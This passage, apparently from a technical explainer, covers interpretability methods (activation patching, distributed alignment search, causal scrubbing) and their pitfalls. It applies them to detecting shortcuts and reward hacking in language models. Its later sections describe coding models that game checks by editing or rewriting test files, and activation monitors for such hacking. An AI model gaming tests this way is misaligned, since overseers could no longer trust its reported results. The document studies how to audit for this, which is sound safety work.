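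A researcher who suspects that a group of activations carries the rule can test this with a swap, running prompt 1 with those activations replaced by their values from prompt 3. The answer should change to "2" if the activations carry the rule from the description, but stay "n" if they carry the rule that fits the test. With prompt 4 as the source, the predictions are reversed. The researcher needs both sources because activations that do nothing would always leave the answer at "n", which matches each account's prediction for one of the two sources.

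A swap late in the network might move the finished answer instead of the rule. To check, the researcher can use different variable names in the two prompts, so that one doubles *x* and the other squares *n*. Moving only the squaring rule into the first run should produce "x", which neither prompt normally produces, while moving the finished answer would produce "n".

### Causal abstraction and interchange accuracy

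The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses activation patching, which it calls interchange intervention, and calls the run that receives the patched activations the base.

To compare a network with a causal model, the researcher needs an alignment. It assigns each variable in the causal model to some part of the network, with a function τ that translates activations into values of the variable. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if, for every input and every intervention,

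τ(network's state after the intervention) = causal model's state after the translated intervention

In the example, changing the activations that stand for the rule must have the same effect on the code as changing the rule itself.

Trained networks rarely satisfy this exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the causal model's predicted output / all swaps tried

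*Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that IIA equals ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. IIA is a stricter test when they differ. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gives the right answer on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. Swapping each of its two internal variables for all 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 swaps. Six of them produce the wrong output, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

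A high IIA favours one account over another only if the two accounts predict different outputs for the swaps. In the coding example, both accounts would get the same score on swaps between prompts 1 and 2, so even a score of 100% would not favour either. If the model's output matched the test-matching account's prediction in 180 of 200 swaps from prompts 3 and 4, that account would score 90% and the specification account at most 10%.

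### Distributed alignment search

Ordinary interchange interventions replace whole neurons or components, but a network may spread a variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND on two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both inputs. The network outputs "true" if the neurons' values add up to more than 1.8.

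On the inputs (0, 1), the two neurons have values −0.34 and 0.94, and the answer is "false". If the first neuron stood for the first input, replacing its value with the one it has on (1, 1), about 0.60, should make the answer "true". But the sum is then only 1.54, so the answer is still "false". Rotating the pair back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal the inputs exactly. Replacing the first coordinate with its value on (1, 1) does produce "true", so the first input is represented along a direction that combines both neurons.

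Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions, and freezes the network's weights. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the causal model supplies the output that the swap should produce. Gradient descent then adjusts a rotation until swapping the chosen dimensions gives those outputs as often as possible. Each swap has the form

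patched activation = base activation + P(source activation − base activation)

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the learned subspace.

Geiger and colleagues used DAS to compare three accounts of a small network that takes four objects and checks whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. The table gives results for the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer. Guessing would score about 0.50.

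| Internal variables in the causal model | IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the first pair match, and whether the second pair match | 1.00 |
| Only whether the first pair match | 0.90 |
| The identity of the first object | 0.52 |

All three accounts solve the task perfectly, so the network's answers could not distinguish them. Searching over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60 for the best account. These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the pairs used to train DAS.

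A second experiment shows that a perfect score can be misleading. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For instance, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 100%. But they could split that subspace into two parts that represented the two words separately, with an IIA of up to 98%. At that point, the network had apparently stored the two words but not yet compared them. The network that compared pairs of objects passed the same check, since its "first pair match" variable did not split into the objects' identities.

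This kind of mistake would be easy to make with a coding model. A subspace that appears to represent "this solution is correct" might contain only the expected and actual outputs.

DAS is also laborious. *PLOT* (2026) notes that it works well once someone has proposed a site, but that finding the site can require fitting a separate alignment at many candidates. Researchers must also choose the number of dimensions, unless they use a variant called Boundless DAS, which learns it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes both versions. Trying more sites and settings increases the chance of finding a good fit by luck.

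### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions mostly test whether the output changes when an explanation of the model's computation predicts that it will. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* makes swaps that should have no effect if the explanation is right, then checks whether the output stays the same.

Any explanation of a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. On the specification account, the activations that carry the rule should depend only on the description, so the researcher can replace them with activations from any other prompt with the same description, even if its visible test differs. The researcher can also replace activations that the account treats as irrelevant with activations from randomly chosen prompts. If the account is right, the model should perform about as well after these replacements. Redwood Research used this method to refine explanations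 of how a small language model continues repeated text and how another model checks whether parentheses balance.

Scrubbing tests everything the explanation leaves out, as well as the variable it names. But like IIA, it can't tell the intended computation from a shortcut if the description and the visible test agree in every prompt in the dataset. Choosing another prompt with the same description then also preserves the rule that fits the test, so a model that only reads the tests would pass. The dataset has to include prompts in which the description and the test disagree.

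### The subspace illusion

DAS searches for a direction that has the right effect, and it may find one that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden neurons:

- *h*₁ = *x*, but the output ignores it
- *h*₂ = 0 on every input, though the output would change if it moved
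- *h*₃ = *x*, and the output depends on it

The output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Replacing *h*₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Suppose the researcher instead patches along the direction that moves *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. The hidden state goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference in *h*₁, which normally has no effect on the output, has pushed *h*₂ to a value it never takes on a real input. A researcher who looked only at the output couldn't tell this patch from the one that replaces *h*₃.

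Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries the position of the names, first in the layer 8 MLP and then in the residual stream just after that layer. The MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the known circuit. They then removed the part of each direction that the next set of weights ignores and repeated the test. They measured the effect as the percentage reduction in the logit difference between the two names, where 100% makes the names equally likely.

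| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP activations has a large effect, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, has almost none. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when the part of it that doesn't change the layer's output is removed. The layer turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on their own. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect under the same test.

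Makelov and colleagues also use dormant pathways to explain why Hase, Bansal and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had found little effect. An edit can activate a dormant pathway in a layer whether or not that layer stores the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the check would also flag *h*₃ as illusory, although it is the neuron that produces the output in the toy network. Part of the *h*₃ direction lies in combinations of neurons whose effects on the output cancel out. Without that part, the patch changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, losing 80% of its effect. Activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so a sound explanation may well include some of that variation.

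Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They think that flipping 4.2% of answers means DAS found nothing in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and prefer to measure the logit difference, since three components this strong would together change the answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, so the two groups agree about where the position information is.

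In experiments on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues also object that such a direction matches only a trivial causal model that returns the source's answer. They recommend training DAS on many examples and testing it on others.

Wu and colleagues are right that the check can reject a sound direction, so failing it doesn't prove that a direction is an illusion. But their reply doesn't make the MLP direction good evidence about how GPT-2 normally solves the task. If the layer usually carried the position signal, patching all of it should have moved the answer the same way. Someone auditing a coding model needs to know whether its cheating normally passes through a subspace, and a direction that works only when the rest of its layer is left unpatched doesn't show that. Patching the whole component for comparison takes one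 extra run.

### Alignment maps that fit anything

DAS uses a rotation, so it assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions. Some variables may not be stored that way, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require it. But allowing any reversible map makes the test worthless, according to Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

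- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- some activation in every layer would produce each possible output
- the network is large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps

Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies the input that produced it. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover both inputs, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the network output that answer. Because the map can do the computation itself, the specification account and the test-matching account of the coding model could both score 100%.

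Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the IOI task, using a causal model with one variable, the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, IIA reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every step, including before training. Linear maps' scores followed the model's ability much more closely.

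By contrast, when Geiger and colleagues earlier ran ordinary DAS on random networks, it scored no better than chance in small networks and improved only when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A rotation is much less able to create a computation that the network lacks, although Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

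The most informative result is that the non-linear map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. It had learned something about particular names, so it was useless for explaining how the model handles names in general.

Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map to linear functions if there is reason to think the variable is linear, and otherwise examining the trade-off between the map's complexity and its accuracy. They do not offer a universal remedy. A stricter procedure seems reasonable for telling an intended computation from a shortcut. The researcher should choose a simple map with few dimensions in advance, and give both accounts the same kind of map and the same amount of training data. The test swaps should use new names, numbers and wording. Repeating the search on a network with random weights shows how much of the score comes from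 the search itself. A linear map might miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated way, so a low score for both accounts would not rule out either one.

### Many narrow rules

Both accounts of the coding model have a single internal variable, but real models often combine many partial rules, none of which would solve the task alone.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how language models do simple arithmetic. They used causal analysis to locate a circuit, then sorted its neurons by the numerical pattern each responds to. They concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a pattern and raise the logits of the answers that fit it. For example, they classified one neuron in layer 30 as responding to results between 4 and 6, among other patterns. The tokens it promotes most include "5",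 "005" and "05".

Such rules can combine to produce a right answer. In a hypothetical model given 47 + 36, one neuron adds 2 to the logit of every number from 80 to 89, and another adds 2 to the logit of every number ending in 3. The logit of 83 rises by 4 and every other number's rises by at most 2, so the model answers 83. Neither neuron calculates the sum, and patching either one alone would reveal only part of the method.

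The same model family may also use more general procedures. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week. The two findings are compatible because a model could represent addition digit by digit and still implement each step with many narrow neurons.

In *Failure by Interference* (2025), Rai, Moran and colleagues studied a task where such a mixture fails. They gave seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, unfinished lines of code such as "print(str(str(str(512", which needs four closing parentheses. The models' vocabularies have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model has to choose the right token. Each number had 150 test prompts. Every model was perfect when the answer was one or two, but most did badly on three and four, and all four GPT-2 models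 scored 0% on four.

Rai and colleagues converted the output of each attention head and MLP neuron directly into logits to see which of the four tokens it favoured. They counted a component as reliable on a subtask if it favoured the right token at least 70% of the time.

| CodeLlama-7b components | Reliable on one subtask | On two | On three | On all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 attention heads | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
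| 131,072 MLP neurons | 852 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Head 0 in layer 30 was the only head that was reliable on all four subtasks, and it was right almost 100% of the time. The whole model averaged 96%, so the other components were slightly lowering its accuracy.

Some of the narrowness comes from how an MLP neuron works. It multiplies a fixed vector by a number that depends on the input. One neuron in layer 19 promotes a single parenthesis when that number is negative and three or four when it is positive. It cannot promote three without also promoting four, so other components have to determine which is correct.

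Rai and colleagues proposed that errors occur when unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. They ranked attention heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the most reliable by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's score from 0% to about 100% on both the three- and four-parenthesis subtasks. Strengthening up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100% on every subtask, except GPT-2 small on the four-parenthesis one. On HumanEval, a general programming benchmark, strengthening 20 heads barely changed the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia but raised Llama 2's from 11.6% to 17.1%.

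This shows that the models contain components that can solve the task but normally have too little influence. It is less direct evidence that the unreliable components cause the errors, because amplifying a good signal enough can correct the output even when no other signal interferes with it. Replacing the unreliable heads' outputs with their outputs on another prompt would have tested whether those heads cause the errors. The prompts were also synthetic, which Rai and colleagues acknowledge may have exaggerated the gains.

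Their results also complicate the idea that a model has a single sound mechanism. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two separate sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%. In GPT-2 medium, strengthening five more heads that a circuit analysis had identified as important lowered accuracy from about 100% to 4%. Those heads only pass information to later components, so strengthening them apparently disrupted later steps.

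### Removing a shortcut

A researcher who can recognise the shortcut inside a model may be able to remove it. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method for doing this with features from sparse autoencoders. They trained a classifier to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, using data in which all the nurses were women and all the professors were men. Gender predicted the label as well as profession did, so nothing in the data favoured the intended cue.

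The researchers found the features with the largest causal effects on the classifier's output, and a person inspected them. The researchers then ablated those that seemed to concern gender instead of profession. On biographies that also included male nurses and female professors, the edited classifier relied much less on gender and identified professions more accurately.

SHIFT can make the edit without examples that separate the two cues, which is useful when such examples are hard to collect. A person must still recognise the unwanted cue from a feature's label, which is easy for gender. It might be much harder to tell "matches the visible tests" from "understands what the tests are for". Checking whether the edit worked also required testing the classifier on people whose gender and profession did not follow the training pattern.

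### When a heuristic is a defect

A narrow rule isn't necessarily a fault. A model can do arithmetic with one neuron for sums in the 80s and others for the remaining ranges, as long as together they cover every sum users will ask for. Many sound programs handle separate cases with separate rules. The classifier's gender cue worked on all the training data but was still a defect, because it fails for people the classifier should handle.

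So the number of rules matters less than whether they cover the inputs people will use the model for. A heuristic is a defect if it gives the wrong answer somewhere in that range and the rest of the model does not correct it. Brittleness therefore depends on the intended use as well as the model. CodeLlama's hundreds of narrow neurons do little harm on this task, since the model is right 96% of the time, but a similar mixture leaves GPT-2 XL unable to close four parentheses.

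A practical measure follows from the comparison of rival accounts. The researcher specifies the intended computation and the suspected proxy, then collects inputs on which they give different answers:

brittleness = separating inputs on which the model gives the proxy's answer / all separating inputs

The inputs must be held out, meaning that the researcher did not use them to form the hypothesis, choose the activations or train the alignment map. They should look as ordinary as possible apart from the conflict. The model's accuracy on similar inputs without a conflict provides a baseline.

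| Task | Intended variable | Suspected proxy | Separating inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line functions | Rule in the description | Rule that fits the visible test | Descriptions and tests that disagree |
| Nurses and professors | Profession | Gender | Male nurses and female professors |
| Mary and John | Who receives the object | Which name occurs only once | Passages that repeat the recipient's name |

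Wang and colleagues found that adding to the prompt sentences that repeated the recipient's name made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name far more often.

The measure applies only to the proxy the researcher has thought of. For example, a model may ignore the visible tests and still depend on the function's name. Answers that match neither the intended computation nor the proxy should be counted separately, since they may be ordinary mistakes.

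The sample also has to be large enough. If a model gives the proxy's answer on 20 of 100 separating inputs, the standard error is 4 percentage points, and the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 28%. Researchers often keep adding examples until the result looks clear, which makes the usual error bars too narrow. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this problem for causal claims about networks with evaluations that stay statistically valid whenever the researcher stops adding examples.

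An auditor should test the model on inputs where the intended computation and the shortcut give different answers, and also swap activations between runs, because swapping can detect a shortcut that behaviour on those inputs doesn't reveal. A coding model might follow the task description whenever it conflicts with the tests, while some of its activations still encode the rule that fits the tests. If swapping those activations changes the model's answers on ordinary prompts, the shortcut is contributing to those answers. The model could start to follow the shortcut even when it conflicts with the description if further training strengthened the shortcut or the description became harder to follow.

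## Patching models trained on flawed rewards

A coding model chooses between "2" and "n" in one token, but a model that cheats on a real programming task may write several hundred tokens of reasoning, run a few commands and then edit a test file. It may also cheat on one attempt but not on the next. Patching can still test what causes the cheating, but the researcher has to decide where to intervene and what to count as an effect.

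### Why a hack is harder to patch than a word

Models usually generate text by sampling, which means choosing each token at random according to its probability. One patched run without a hack is therefore weak evidence, because an unpatched run might not contain one either. The researcher has to compare how often the model hacks with and without the patch. If a model hacks on half of its attempts, an estimate from 20 attempts has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and 400 attempts reduce it to 2.5.

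Matched prompts are also scarce. It is easy to write two sentences that differ only in whether they name the Eiffel Tower or the Colosseum, but programming tasks usually differ in many details. Even when the prompts match, the sampled outputs soon diverge, and after that the positions in the two runs no longer correspond.

Reward hacking may not arise at any single token. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) used SAE features and simple classifiers to look for signs of reward hacking as models generated text. These signs often appeared before the final output and persisted through the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, though their timing differed between models. The classifiers only read activations, so they don't show that the early signals cause the hack. If a model has already written that changing the test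 is the easiest approach, patching one later activation leaves that sentence in the context, where it can still affect later tokens.

A patch can have an incomplete effect even in arithmetic. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced a model's activations at the last eight tokens before the model worked out one column of a calculation. The new activations came from a matched problem with a different carry into that column. In 42.2% of cases, the patch made the model favour the digit that the other carry implied, but it never produced the complete predicted answer. The mechanism may involve more tokens or layers than the experiment patched.

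### Designing the test

A workable experiment changes one fact about the scoring and keeps everything else the same:

1. Write two prompts for the same task that differ only in that fact, such as whether the test file is "editable" or "protected", with the same number of tokens.
2. Add the same partial transcript to both, ending where the model has just seen a test fail and is about to choose its next command. This is the decision point, and the positions before it line up.
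3. Run the model on one prompt and store its activations.
4. Run it on the other prompt, patch one layer or component at the decision point, and sample a few hundred continuations.
5. Use a fixed rule to class each continuation as a hack, an honest attempt or neither.
6. Repeat with control patches, and then with many other tasks.

The third class in step 5 matters because a patch that garbles the output also lowers the hack rate. The researcher should also count attempted hacks, since any attempt to edit a protected file fails.

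One useful control patches in activations from another prompt with the *same* fact about the scoring, which shows how much patching itself disrupts the model. Other controls patch different layers or the same number of random directions. Suppose the model attempts a hack in 60% of unpatched continuations, 35% after the patch, and 55% after the same-fact control. The fact about the scoring then accounts for about 20 points of the 25-point drop. With 200 continuations in each condition, the standard error of that 20-point difference is about 5 points. But all those continuations start from one transcript, so adding tasks is usually more informative than adding samples.

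Researchers can avoid sampling by scoring two completions they have chosen in advance. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) does this to compare a base model with one trained on human preferences:

Δ log p = log p(good completion | prompt) − log p(bad completion | prompt)

For reward hacking, the two completions could be an honest solution and a hack that the model once wrote. Comparing them takes little compute and works for long outputs, but it covers only two of the many texts the model could produce. A patch might make one hack less likely and a differently worded hack more likely, so researchers should check any important result by sampling continuations.

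### Training as the treatment

A researcher can also compare two checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved before and after training. Both checkpoints can read the same text, so the researcher doesn't need to match prompts. If the trained model hacks and the original doesn't, the trained model provides the clean run. Noising then means putting the original's activations into the trained model, and denoising means the reverse.

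Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give a good template, although they trained with correct rewards. Their Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, for reasoning at length, and a non-thinking mode, triggered by an empty thinking block in the prompt. Reinforcement learning in the non-thinking mode made the models much better at competition mathematics. Zhu and colleagues suspected that training had largely reactivated the thinking mode instead of teaching new methods.

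Using only the original model and training prompts, the experimenters looked for eight directions in each layer that separate the two modes. While one checkpoint of Qwen3-8B generated its answer, the other processed the same tokens, and the experimenters swapped only the part of the activations along those directions. They did this at every position in every layer except the last.

| Model writing the answer | Activations along the eight directions | Accuracy |
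|---|---|---|
| Trained | Its own | 0.411 |
| Original | Its own | 0.189 |
| Trained | From the original | 0.244 |
| Original | From the trained model | 0.300 |

The total effect of training is 0.222. The NIE is 0.411 − 0.244 = 0.167, or 75% of the gain, and the PIE is 0.300 − 0.189 = 0.111, or 50%. Patching the eight directions along which the activations vary most removed 22% of the gain and transferred 25%. For eight random directions, the figures were −3% and 10%, respectively. Zhu and colleagues fixed the main comparison before they saw any test results, so they could not choose its layers based on those results.

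Each accuracy comes from 180 answers (two for each of 90 problems), so its standard error is roughly 3 to 4 points. The difference between NIE and PIE, about 6 points, could easily be noise. The main effect is more secure, and other evidence supports it. When the researchers tripled the weight change from training, 51% of the model's answers contained the marker that closes a thinking block, even though there was no opening marker and the reward didn't depend on the closing one.

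A study of reward hacking would measure the hack rate instead of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' result also suggests that a higher score after training may come from an ability the model already had rather than from a new skill or exploit.

### What a hybrid of two checkpoints can show

Researchers often find that a behaviour learned in training depends on the later layers. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tests whether those layers would work without the earlier ones that were trained alongside them. He splits each model in two and runs all four combinations of early and late layers. If Δ is the effect of replacing the original's late layers with the trained ones, then

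C = Δ after the trained early layers − Δ after the original early layers

This is the interaction effect (INT) again, with training replacing the change of prompt. For OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the late layers raised the preference for the trained model's token by nearly the same amount whether they followed the original early layers (3.43 logits) or the trained ones (3.28). Across five pairs of base and instruction-trained models, the late layers added only 0.76 logits after the original early layers but 2.44 after the trained ones.

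The training answers alone don't determine which pattern appears. Zhou trained models to give identical answers to either ordinary requests for a format such as JSON or made-up codes for the same formats. The codes raised C by 5.56 logits on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 on Llama-3.1-8B. Two models could therefore learn the same hack but distribute its computation differently across their layers. A patch that locates the hack in a few late layers does not show that those layers could produce it alone.

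A patched model can also behave like neither of the checkpoints it combines. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a score was 0.43 for the base Apertus model and −0.04 after fine-tuning. Patching the fine-tuned model's states into the base model at layer 12, at positions after the text being judged, lowered the score to −0.48. This drop is nearly twice the difference between the checkpoints, so some of it must come from combining their states. Copying activations between checkpoints on the same input, as in the arithmetic study, helps measure this disruption.

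Researchers can swap weights instead of activations to look for where training changed a model. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), activation patching finds where information relevant to a behaviour takes effect while the model runs, which may be somewhere else. If training alters layer 5 but not layer 20, layer 20 will still produce different activations because its input has changed. Swapping layer 20's activations may then alter the behaviour, but swapping its weights cannot, because training left them the same.

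The choice of checkpoints to compare affects how much they differ in ways other than reward hacking. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained models on coding tasks in which they could rewrite the tests. The models first tried to hack and failed, then went back to solving the problems honestly, and later hacked successfully. Comparing a checkpoint from the honest phase with one from the final phase should isolate the hack better than comparing the final model with one not trained on the tasks.

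Patching results from a model deliberately trained to cheat may not apply to one that learned to cheat by accident. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow topic shifts a model's activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Adding that shift to the activations makes the model write text resembling its training data. In such a model, a patch might change the hack rate by removing this general bias towards the training topic, and the same patch might do nothing in an ordinary model. The paper also found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the bias.

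### Qwen2.5-Math and the spurious rewards

The most direct attempt to trace a flawed reward's effects through a model's layers concerns the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that this family of models improved greatly on standard mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random, depended only on the answer's format, or went to incorrect answers. Mingqi Wu and colleagues argued that Qwen2.5 had probably seen the benchmark questions and answers before, and that the training made it better at recalling them.

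In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism. They gave the model the beginnings of benchmark questions and checked whether it could complete and answer them. From the results, they treated MATH-500 and MinervaMath as leaked, meaning the model had already seen them, and used LiveMathBench as a clean comparison. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B showed no sign of having memorised the questions.

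Yan and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is more surprising to the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of questions and answers. On LiveMathBench, both measures stayed high. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They conclude that Qwen was learning to retrieve answers, and that this weakened its general grasp of the text.

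Next, they patched activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. This is denoising with training as the treatment, though they call it path patching. Patching MLPs recovered more accuracy than patching attention heads. Recovery was high from the early layers up to layer 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21.

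Yan and colleagues propose that layers 18 to 20 (the "functional anchor") trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer, and that layers from 21 onwards (the "structural adapters") adapt the signal so the model can output it. The recovery curve only weakly supports the claim about layers 18 to 20, because patching early layers worked about as well. The other measurements do point to the middle of the network. For example, a probe trained to distinguish questions the model got right only after training from those it had always got right was most accurate at layer 20. But such a probe might be detecting how difficult the questions are.

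One of their case studies asks for *a* + *b* when the solution to −4 < 2(*x* − 1) < 8 is *a* < *x* < *b*. They present it as an obvious case of leakage. Reading the intermediate layers as if they were the last one shows the right answer, 4, emerging around layers 19 to 23. But the model's written solution correctly derives −1 and 5 before adding them. In a failed attempt at the same question, the model didn't add 1 to the upper bound and answered 3. The later MLPs still promoted "4" in that attempt, which could indicate memory, but the two attempts contain different text, so comparing them doesn't isolate recall from ordinary calculation.

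### Resetting weights and keeping them

The strongest evidence comes from swapping weights. Yan and colleagues restored the base model's MLP weights in chosen layers of the trained model to see how much of the gain disappeared. They also did the reverse, keeping the trained weights in only a few layers. They ran both tests on the questions they had classed as leaked, which the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The table shows their results for MinervaMath.

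| Layers with trained weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 88% |
| All except 18–20 | 72% |
| All except 21–22 | 78% |
| Only 18–22 | 46% |
| Only 18–20 | 42% |
| Only 21–22 | 32% |
| None (the base model) | 50% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 16 points of a 38-point gain. On MATH-500, where the base model scored 78%, the same reset lowered accuracy from 98% to 86%, removing 12 points of a 20-point gain. Resetting layers 21 and 22 removed only 6 points. So the weight changes in layers 18 to 20 contribute to the higher scores.

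Layers 18 to 20 don't produce those scores alone. Keeping only their trained weights gave 42%, which is worse than the base model, and adding layers 21 and 22 raised this only to 46%. For layers 18 to 20, the NIE is 16 points, the PIE is −8 and INT is 24, so their trained weights help only when other layers keep theirs too. In Zhou's instruction-trained models, by contrast, the late layers still helped a little when they followed the original early layers. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that neither group of layers is sufficient and describe the two as a collaborative circuit. But the two groups together also fail to beat the base model, so the proposed circuit must be missing something essential. Most of the MinervaMath gain remains after layers 18 to 20 are reset, so other layers must be able to sustain it.

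The evidence that layers 18 to 20 are special is also weaker than it looks. That reset changed three layers, while the reset of layers 21 and 22 changed two. Per layer, the first reset lowered the score on MATH-500 by 4 points and the second by 3, and on MinervaMath the drops were 5.3 and 5 points. Resetting every group of three layers in turn would show whether 18 to 20 stand out, which comparing these two groups can't. Results from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, give some support for the location. Replacing the same three layers cut correct answers on 38 questions from 15 to 1, and the largest average drop for a single MLP was at layer 18.

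In another test, Yan and colleagues put random weights into layers 18 to 20, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 34%. They take this as evidence that the layers are critical for retrieval. Random weights in any three layers might do similar damage, so this result needs the same control.

### Choosing questions by their outcome

The base model scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions and 50% on the leaked MinervaMath questions, even though the leaked questions are supposed to be ones it gets wrong. It must have answered many of them differently on different occasions, because of sampling or changed settings.

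This can happen even if training has no effect. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, both before and after training. About 30% × 70% = 21% of the questions, or 105, will be wrong before training and right after. An analyst would class all 105 as fixed by training, even though the original model would get about 70% of them right on another try. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the trained model's 98% suggests that training made the answers more reliable, but labeling the questions "wrong before, right after" overstates the change.

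The way the questions were selected also makes it harder to interpret which ones are sensitive to resetting layers. Yan and colleagues compared the leaked questions with stable ones, which the model got right both before and after training. Resetting layers hardly changed accuracy on the stable questions, so the researchers infer that genuine reasoning doesn't depend on these layers. But stable questions are probably easier, and a small disturbance anywhere in the network should do more harm to questions the model only just gets right. To rule out this explanation, they would need to compare leaked and stable questions with the same success rate.

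On LiveMathBench, accuracy on the wrong-then-right questions stayed at 70% across the weight swaps, and the stable questions were more sensitive. This counts against the idea that borderline questions are always more fragile, and it conflicts with the claim that reasoning is robust to changes in these layers. Yan and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences between the two sets of questions, but such differences could equally explain the original pattern on MATH-500.

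The test sets are probably small as well. All the accuracies for the 7-billion-parameter model's weight swaps are even-numbered percentages, as they would be if each set had 50 questions. In that case, the drop from 98% to 86% is a net change of six answers.

Llama and OLMo showed no recovery when Yan and colleagues patched them, but they had hardly improved under spurious rewards, so there was little to recover. Qwen3-8B is a more informative comparison because it improved a lot and showed signs of having memorised the questions. Its patching curve still resembled those of Llama and OLMo and lacked the pattern that Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed in the middle layers. Yan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B's memories were less strongly activated. It may also store or retrieve them in another way.

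### Steering and the gated audit

Yan and colleagues then scaled the activity of ten MLP neurons in one layer at a time. At layer 18, weakening the neurons lowered accuracy on the leaked benchmarks by 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. They found no systematic pattern on the clean benchmark.

The neurons were ranked partly by whether each one promotes the tokens of the correct answer, so strengthening them could raise accuracy even if the model had memorised nothing. The effects are also small relative to the noise. In a heatmap covering all 28 layers, every accuracy is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit 40 questions per cell, so one changed answer would move a cell by 2.5 points. The values range from 32.5% to 57.5%, and the highest is in a layer before layer 18.

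In their last, more selective experiment, a probe at layer 19 scores each question for signs of leakage. They halve the activity of 50 neurons in that layer only if the score passes a strict threshold. If the answer then becomes wrong, they count it as dependent on the shortcut.

| Questions | Gate opened | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, wrong before training and right after | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.16% |
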